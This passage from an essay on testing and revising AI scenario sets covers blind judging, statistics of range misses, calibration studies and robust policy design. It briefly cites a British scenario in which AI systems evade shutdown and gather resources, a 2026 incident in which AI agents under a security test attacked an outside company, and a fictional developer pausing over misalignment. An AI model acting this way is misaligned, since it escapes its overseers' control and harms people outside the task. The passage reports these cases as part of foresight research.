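1. Archive a dated copy of the ensemble and mark the passages that count. Scenarios and their variants do. Remarks elsewhere in the document go in a separate column.
2. Before the period begins, ask someone who has not read the ensemble to list developments that may or may not happen, including ordinary ones.
3. Fix a rule for sampling events that are not on the list, such as the main AI story of each month in a named newspaper.
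4. Describe every event in one sentence, at an agreed level of detail, before anyone compares it with the ensemble.
5. Mix the real events with invented ones of the same sort that did not happen.
6. Give the mixture to two judges who do not know which events are real. For each event, they decide separately whether the text contains it and, if not, what kind of surprise it would be.
7. Publish the surprises, the non-surprises and the cases on which the judges disagreed.

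Without the third step, the protocol would miss Shackle's unexpected events, because a list written in advance cannot include what nobody imagined.

Blind judging is difficult with famous events. The judges can assess the advance list before the period starts, when nobody knows the outcomes. For the sampled events, the organiser can remove names and dates and choose judges who do not follow AI closely.

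Judges also need a rule for vague text. A passage should count as containing an event only if the judge can name a likely development of the same general kind that the passage does not cover. For example, the OECD's experts pointed to possible "unknown unknowns". That phrase covers every development, so it cannot count as a mention of any particular event. A passage about AI systems evading shutdown can count, because it does not cover an attack in which criminals stay in control of the AI.

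The invented events show whether a set has few surprises only because it is broad. If the judges find 90% of the real events in a text and 85% of the invented ones, the text hardly helps a reader distinguish what happened from what did not. A text that contains 60% of the real events and 20% of the invented ones has four times as many surprises, but a reader learns far more from it. A real event is three times as likely as an invented one to appear in this text, compared with 1.06 times as likely for the broad text.

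Agreement between the judges needs a baseline too. If each judge finds 80% of the events in the text, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement on 75% of the events would be little better than chance.

### How many surprises to expect

Some surprises are a sign of honest ranges. An author who gives a 90% range is saying that the true value will fall outside it one time in ten. With twenty such ranges, two misses are expected. If the ranges are independent, the chance of exactly k misses is

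P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k ranges out of twenty. Adding up the terms from six to twenty gives about 1%. Six misses would therefore be strong evidence that the ranges were too narrow. No misses at all would be weak evidence that they were too wide, since this happens 12% of the time with well-judged ranges.

AI quantities are rarely independent. A slump in investment would reduce spending on chips, the size of training runs and company valuations together. Suppose that the twenty ranges form five blocks of four, and that all four ranges in a block hit or miss together. Two or more blocks then miss with a probability of

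1 − 0.9^5 − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4 = 8%

Missing two blocks means missing eight ranges. If the ranges were independent, eight or more misses would occur about once in 2,400 tests, but with these blocks they occur about once in twelve. A tester who ignores the blocks could reject a sound ensemble over two pieces of bad luck. The blocks have to be fixed in advance, because an author whose ranges failed can always find some connection between them.

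Sets without probabilities need a different calculation. Suppose that reality and the N members of an ensemble are independent draws from the same distribution. There are then N + 1 values, each equally likely to be the highest. Reality is the highest with probability 1/(N + 1) and the lowest with the same probability, so it falls outside the range of the members with probability

2 / (N + 1)

If the real outcome is equally likely to take any rank among the members' values, the chance that it falls outside their range is 40% for four members and 33% for five. An ensemble would need nineteen members to bring this down to 10%. With four members and five unrelated quantities, at least one quantity would fall outside its range 92% of the time (1 − 0.6^5), so a small ensemble that never produced a surprise would be unusual.

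Scenario authors usually choose some scenarios for being extreme rather than drawing them all at random, so outcomes fall outside the range less often than the formula implies. In the British set of 2026, the scenarios include both the lowest and highest possible scores on each of the six uncertainties. An outcome can fall outside that range only by going off the scale, so 33% is far too high a benchmark.

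An ensemble's members can also be too similar. The OECD paths for the software time horizon had hardly separated by May 2026, so their range was only 12 minutes wide. The real value did not have to follow the assumptions the paths shared, so the chance that it would fall outside the range was much higher than 40%. The formula is therefore best used as a reminder that a few scenarios cover only a narrow range of outcomes, not as a threshold an ensemble must meet.

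### How often experts' ranges fail

Research on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, suggests that the ranges people state are usually too narrow. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the early experiments and used the term "surprise index" for the share of true values outside the widest range a person had stated. In one of these experiments, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed it 34% of the time before training and 19% after.

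Those students were answering questions outside their field, but specialists have the same problem. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) questioned epidemiologists and ecologists about their own subjects. Even with an improved method of asking, ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time contained it 68% of the time.

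Executives did much worse. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior financial executives over ten years. The actual return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. But these forecasts have the block problem on a large scale. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same market, so one crash could produce hundreds of misses, and the number of separate tests was closer to forty than to 13,300.

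None of this gives a normal surprise rate for AI scenarios, most of which don't include probabilities. It does suggest what to expect if future scenarios include them. If their 90% ranges missed 30% of the time, twenty independent ranges would produce six misses on average. A tester who flagged only six or more misses would detect this overconfidence 58% of the time, so passing the test would be weak evidence of good calibration.

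### A trial with four developments

The protocol can be tried on four developments of 2025 and 2026:

- In January 2025, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its capable, cheaply trained open-weight model.
- In May 2026, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.
- In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a security test attacked an outside company.
- In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for safety reasons, and Anthropic reported a narrower pause.

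Checking the four developments against three texts gives twelve comparisons. Three drop out because the development came before the text: DeepSeek's release for the OECD paper, and both that release and the time horizon for the British scenarios of June 2026. Two more drop out because the British text of 2024 has no figure comparable to the time horizon, and because the OECD paper covers what AI systems can do, not accidents, which puts the attack outside its scope. That leaves seven. For the 2024 text, only the scenario summaries count, and the rest of the executive summary and the introduction go in the separate column. DeepSeek's release came after that text's stated date of January 2024 but before its publication. The trial accepts the stated date because the text describes the leading models as of October 2023.

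Whether GO-Science's scenarios included the DeepSeek release depends on how the event is defined. In its 2024 text, GO-Science expected a few large technology companies to dominate the frontier for the next few years, but said that smaller companies and open-source developers could disrupt this if computing power, data and funding became less of a barrier. One of its scenarios includes highly capable open-source models, and in another, authoritarian states run moderately capable systems. The set therefore covers the release of a highly capable open model, but no single scenario summary describes a Chinese company cheaply training a model close to the frontier and releasing it openly.

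METR's time-horizon figure was far above every OECD path for May 2026. But the OECD paper gives task lengths only for mid-2030, and the May values come from applying its growth rules. A strict judge would record METR's figure as outside the envelope, while a lenient one would wait until 2030.

In one of the 2024 scenarios, serious harm comes from a mix of misuse and accidents. A lenient judge might accept "accidents" as a mention of the attack, but it fails under the rule for vague text because the word could cover almost any unintended AI incident.

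The 2026 scenarios are much closer. In Open Frontier, the Government Office for Science describes operators losing control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. It attributes this to misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread between agents. The office published this about a month before the attack. A lenient judge would give it credit, but a strict judge would say the mechanism was different, because the harm doesn't begin in a safety or security test in any of the five scenarios. Elsewhere the office asks what would happen if agreed checks on AI systems failed, but its example is that nobody can evaluate a general system for every use, not that a check itself causes damage.

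In 2024, GO-Science mentioned the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It also noted that many people wanted slower development so that regulators could keep up. Both remarks belong in the separate column because no scenario summary includes a pause.

Hobbs and colleagues allow that progress could stall or slow because policy deliberately holds back development. A lenient judge could count that as a mention, but a strict one would object that the developers acted on their own. In the British scenarios of 2026, dangerous incidents lead to better safety techniques in Augmented Growth and competitors neglect safety in Take-Off, but no developer stops training in any of the scenarios.

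The verdicts are as follows:

| Development | Text | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's release | British, 2024 | No surprise | Unforeseen combination |
| Time horizon | OECD | No surprise | Value outside the envelope |
| Attack by agents | British, 2024 | No surprise | Event not mentioned |
| Attack by agents | British, 2026 | No surprise | Another mechanism |
| Pauses in training | British, 2024 | Event not mentioned | Event not mentioned |
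| Pauses in training | OECD | No surprise | Another mechanism |
| Pauses in training | British, 2026 | Event not mentioned | Event not mentioned |

The lenient judge counted two surprises in seven comparisons, and the strict judge counted seven. Neither figure is a fair estimate of how often these ensembles miss something, because the four developments were chosen for being striking and the judging was not blind. The seven comparisons also cover only those four developments, and the same office wrote two of the three texts.

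Counting ordinary developments would lower both rates. In 2026, for example, large businesses used AI far more than small ones, according to the Government Office for Science. One of the 2024 scenario summaries describes "mixed uptake across society", which covers this difference. The passage also meets the rule for vague text, because it would not cover near-universal use. Adding thirteen more comparisons like this one, none of them surprises, would lower the rates to 10% and 35%.

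The pauses are the only development that both judges count as a surprise, and they do so for both British sets. The office knew of the idea, since it had cited the request for a pause in 2024. The pauses were an imaginable surprise in Schneider's sense, because people outside the office had anticipated them. Many had publicly called for a pause, and in one of the two endings of *AI 2027* the leading developer slows down after signs that its systems are misaligned.

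## Revising the ensemble after a surprise

Forecasters can respond to a surprise in six ways, and the right one depends on whether the fault lies in the measurement, one number, one member of the ensemble or the list of drivers.

| Response | When it is warranted |
|---|---|
| Leave the set alone | The measurement is doubtful, the event is outside the set's scope, or surprises are no more frequent than expected |
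| Reweight the members | The set has weights, and the evidence fits some members better than others |
| Widen a range | Values keep falling outside it, but the drivers still explain them |
| Add a member | Something happened that no member contains and that a plan would have to deal with |
| Retire a member | It required something that did not happen, as with RCP8.5 |
| Rebuild from new drivers | Several surprises have a common cause that is not among the drivers |

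Leaving the ensemble unchanged after a surprise is often correct. Even well-judged ranges miss sometimes, and widening a range after every miss would eventually make them all too wide. When misses are too frequent, an author can work out how far to widen the ranges from the rate of misses, but not from a single miss. Suppose an author's 80% ranges have contained the true value only 68% of the time, as happened with the ecologists and epidemiologists in the calibration study. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges should be about 29% wider.

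The three AI ensembles have no weights, so they cannot be reweighted. Calling one scenario "the most relevant" would introduce a weight without stating it.

The training pauses of August 2026 require a revision of the British scenario set of June 2026. In that set, the Government Office for Science divides capability into eight smaller uncertainties, including computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, but none of them is developers' willingness to continue. Adding a scenario in which developers hold back would be a small revision. If restraint also turned out to affect access and global cooperation, the office would have to rebuild the set with restraint as a driver that varies across all the scenarios.

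### Revisions that can fail

When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the theory and change some other assumption. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as the change led to new predictions. He called such a change progressive, and called a series of changes that only accounted for past failures degenerating.

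When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Astronomers later tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. They could check both explanations with a telescope. Blaming "some unknown influence" would also have protected Newton's theory, but no observation could have refuted that explanation.

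The same standard applies to the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, whose plateau AI systems have probably passed. A revision such as "The 80% horizon will stay below 8 hours until mid-2030" could turn out to be false, whereas "The plateau will come later" is compatible with any time horizon METR could report. If the revision also attributed the plateau to an electricity shortage, critics could check whether the largest training runs had stopped growing.

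Lakatos set no deadline for a declining theory to recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists therefore can't use Lakatos's standard to decide when to give up. Scenario authors can avoid this problem by naming a date by which their new claim should come true. The standard is also less useful for a scenario added to the ensemble only as a possibility, which needs the same vetting as any other new scenario.

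### The British revision of 2026

The British office gave three main reasons for replacing its 2023 scenarios: rapid gains in capability, much higher investment and use, and changed geopolitics. The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. DeepSeek's release helped end America's uncontested lead, and American policy moved from safety towards growth.

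The office decided that its five uncertainties still covered the main questions. It renamed four of them and made two larger changes, all in response to peer review. It split labour displacement from adoption, so a scenario can describe separately how widely people use AI and what happens to jobs. It also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, from access to capability.

In an annex, the office matches four of the new scenarios with their closest predecessors. Augmented Growth is new. It replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes the office merged into Take-Off. The scores below run from 1 to 5, with the old score first:

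| Old scenario → new scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI Wild West → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

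Ten of the twenty scores changed, and the annex gives reasons for six of the changes. The office does not explain the lower capability and safety scores in Transformation Economy, or the changes to access and adoption in Take-Off. It also gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2 in the annex but 3 in the scenario itself.

The table does not show the largest miss. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both score 1 for capability, but the meaning of 1 has changed. In the older set, GO-Science described the low end as gradual improvement in systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By June 2026 the office considered that AI systems "already operate with high autonomy". Events had therefore ruled out the old low end four years early. The new low end is a system that automates many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones. Open Frontier's capability score is also misleading.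 It fell from 3 to 1, yet the scenario's AI systems outperform experts at software engineering, while those in AI Wild West were only "moderately capable".

Some of the changes corrected mistakes that no event had exposed. The office raised adoption in Transformation Economy because many firms would have to use AI before large numbers of jobs disappeared, which was equally true in 2023. It lowered the safety score in Take-Off partly because the old score did not reflect the scenario's main themes.

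The office comes closest to admitting it was wrong about the world when it remarks that Slow Burn reflects more clearly how AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". This presents the change as a clarification, although the old scenario had failed. Lowering Slow Burn's adoption score from 2 to 1 only updates the starting point, since the lowest score now means widespread use. The office added Augmented Growth for balance, not in response to a surprise, having deliberately left largely benign futures out of the first set.

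The separate score for jobs is the best change by Lakatos's standard. In Augmented Growth, about half of businesses have adopted AI and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, most businesses have adopted it and unemployment reaches recession levels. "About half" and "most" may be hard to tell apart in 2030, but unemployment figures could separate the two scenarios.

Redefining the capability scale is the weakest way to revise the ensemble. If a score of 1 always means "somewhat better than today", readers of each new edition won't see how far the last one fell short. The office could prevent this by scoring present capabilities on the old scale before replacing it.

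### The catch-all problem

Authors who use probabilities can reserve some for a catch-all, but they can't calculate how much a surprise should raise it. Suppose that an ensemble has four scenarios and a catch-all with the probabilities below. The likelihood is the chance of the observation if that scenario is true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and dividing by the sum of all five products, gives the probability after the observation:

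| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior, if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.1 | Posterior, if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.2 | 0.01 | 3% | 2% |
| Scenario B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 19% | 13% |
| Scenario C | 0.3 | 0.10 | 39% | 26% |
| Scenario D | 0.1 | 0.20 | 26% | 17% |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 13% | 43% |

The four scenarios' products add up to 0.067. If L is the catch-all's likelihood, its posterior is

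0.1 × L / (0.067 + 0.1 × L)

This can range from 0 to 60%. At 13% the authors might keep their set of scenarios, but at 43% they should probably look for what they missed.

Nothing determines L, the likelihood of the observation under the catch-all. An expert can judge how likely an observation would be in scenario C because C describes a specific world. The catch-all covers every world that nobody described, so L is an average of the observation's likelihood across all of them, weighted by how probable each world is. Calculating that average would require describing those worlds, which would make the catch-all unnecessary.

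The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the listed hypotheses. C is 1.5 times as probable as D in both columns, so this comparison does not depend on L. However, it cannot show that all four scenarios are poor. The authors can still calculate the break-even value of L. The observation had a probability of 0.067 / 0.9, or 7.4%, under the four scenarios together, so the catch-all becomes more probable whenever L is higher than that. They can also check whether their advice changes between L = 0.1 and L = 0.5. If it doesn't, they can leave L unspecified.

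Adding a scenario after the event can also give that scenario too high a probability. Suppose the authors write scenario E, move 0.04 of the catch-all's prior to it, and give the observation a likelihood of 0.9 under E. If L is 0.1 for the rest of the catch-all, E's posterior is 33%. That would be right if they would have given E a 4% chance beforehand, but they chose that figure after seeing the event that E was written to fit. It is safer to judge E only by later evidence.

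### Preparing before the next surprise

Keeping dated versions of the ensemble is the easiest way to prepare for a surprise. The office's 2026 document gives three dates for its earlier report: April 2024 in the table of contents, April 2025 in the annex heading and January 2024 in the annex table. A version number would prevent this confusion. A log could also label each change as a correction, a response to an event or a new starting point. Authors should keep grading old editions until their end dates. Otherwise, an ensemble that they replace every year is never tested over a long period.

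Scenario builders can also decide in advance what would make them revisit the set. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, proposes observable triggers. It suggests revising the assumptions behind slower scenarios if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the review under human direction.

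The software trigger needs a success rate, and the research trigger needs a definition of "half of AI research". That could mean half of the tasks or half of the working hours, and AI might do 80% of the tasks while saving only 30% of the time. The companies also own the best data on research automation, so an outsider may not learn that the threshold has been crossed.

Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. An indicator can instead start a review. For example, the ensemble's authors could promise to meet within a month and publish which of the six responses they have chosen.

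Authors can build some shocks into the scenarios beforehand. The British office suggests testing a plan against policies that fail, trends that stop and unexpected events. As an example of a trend that stops, it asks what would happen if big technology companies could no longer catch up with a competitor at the frontier. Officials apply these shocks to the finished scenarios.

Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, a paper that has not been peer-reviewed, puts them into the pathways. He extends the scoring method of cross-impact balance analysis and runs an energy example in four ways:

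- with one stronger shock in a single period
- with a different set of scores for each storyline, combined with shocks of different sizes
- with uncertain scores, whose uncertainty can grow over time
- with random disturbances only, for comparison

A single band from the lowest to the highest result would not show which of these caused the variation. The earlier invented example of capability, access and relations between countries shows why that matters. In its future with higher capability, controlled access and rivalry, rivalry scores +2 and cooperation −2. If a serious accident shifts 3 points from rivalry to cooperation for one period, countries cooperate during that period. This lowers the score for higher capability to 1 − 1 = 0, which is a tie, so capability stays high and rivalry returns when the shock ends.

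If cooperation's effect on higher capability is −2 instead of −1, capability falls during the shock, access becomes open, and the countries keep cooperating after the shock passes. Whether the accident has a temporary or a permanent effect therefore depends on one uncertain score. Ross cautions that the share of runs ending in a given state is not the probability of that state, because the scores are expert judgements.

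Computers can also search for futures that a workshop left out. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that takes a list of actors and possible events and returns one scenario for each distinct outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events. An analyst can rerun it whenever conditions change.

The researchers tested the program from the situation of 1 January 2021. For six countries and up to five events, it produced eight scenarios, which together put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. These included all three wars that broke out among the six countries in the next five years. If wars struck pairs at random, the chance of this would be about 2%. But wars are much more likely between hostile countries, and the researchers already knew the outcomes when they ran the test. For the Suez Canal, the program's scenarios included the blockage of March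 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the production stops of January 2024. The program can combine events in ways nobody considered, but an analyst has to put each type of event into the model first.

When a search returns hundreds of futures, a small set is representative if it preserves the differences that matter for a decision. Baader, Moret and colleagues (2023), in *Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions*, used decision trees to reduce 1,000 global energy scenarios to three storylines, which differed in how far they electrified heating and how far they electrified industry. The modellers had required all 1,000 scenarios to keep warming below 2 °C, so a government that expects to miss that target would need other storylines. Ross cites an argument by Eriksson and colleagues (2022) that representativeness also requires attention to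 "unknown unknowns" and to uncertainty about how factors interact, which no summary of existing scenarios can supply.

### Policies that hold up outside the envelope

Since any ensemble will miss some outcomes, a government can choose policies that depend less on the ensemble being right. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out this approach, robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a proposed policy against a very large number of computer-generated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, then change the policy and test it again. They want a policy that does well enough over a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely future.

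A small invented example shows how this works. A government plans to expand its AI inspectorate when the 80% time horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week. Hiring takes 12 months, and the inspectors must be in place before the horizon reaches 167 hours, about a working month. An alternative plan starts hiring at 8 hours. The table shows how much time each plan allows:

| Pace of progress | From 40 to 167 hours | From 8 to 167 hours |
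|---|---|---|
| OECD, Progress Continues | 14 months | 31 months |
| OECD, Progress Accelerates | 7 months | 17 months |
| Pace from August 2025 to May 2026, one doubling every 3.2 months | 7 months | 14 months |

The first plan works only if the horizon takes more than 5.8 months to double. The second works for doubling times as short as 2.7 months, so it would still work at the recent pace, which was faster than any OECD path for those months. This comparison doesn't require estimating how likely each pace is. If the government also cut its hiring time to six months, the second plan would work for doubling times as short as 1.4 months. The drawback of starting early is that progress might stall at 10 hours, leaving the government with inspectors it doesn't yet need.

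Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that they expect to be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. These choices are plausible, but whether a policy helps in every scenario depends on which scenarios are in the set. In its first set of scenarios, GO-Science called AI skills a "low regret" area because every scenario looked better if more people could use AI safely and effectively. In the Take-Off scenario of 2026, most people can no longer contribute much through mental work, and they approve AI recommendations they hardly understand, so training them to use AI would help far less.

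The computer-generated futures have the same weakness, because somebody chose what could vary in them. The inspectorate example assumes that the danger begins when AI can complete month-long tasks. But AI agents attacked an outside company in July 2026, two months after METR reported an 80% time horizon of about three hours, so both plans would have started too late.

Analysts can also reintroduce probabilities without noticing when they count the futures in which a policy succeeds. The first plan succeeds in 52% of futures if they spread the doubling time evenly between 2 and 10 months, but in 79% if they spread it evenly between 2 and 20 months.

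Robustness also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can cite catastrophic risks to justify almost any amount of precaution, while the harms of precaution are easy to overlook. For example, premature rules may favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the research that never took place. They also accept that many of the preparations they recommend may come too late if AI reaches human level before 2030.
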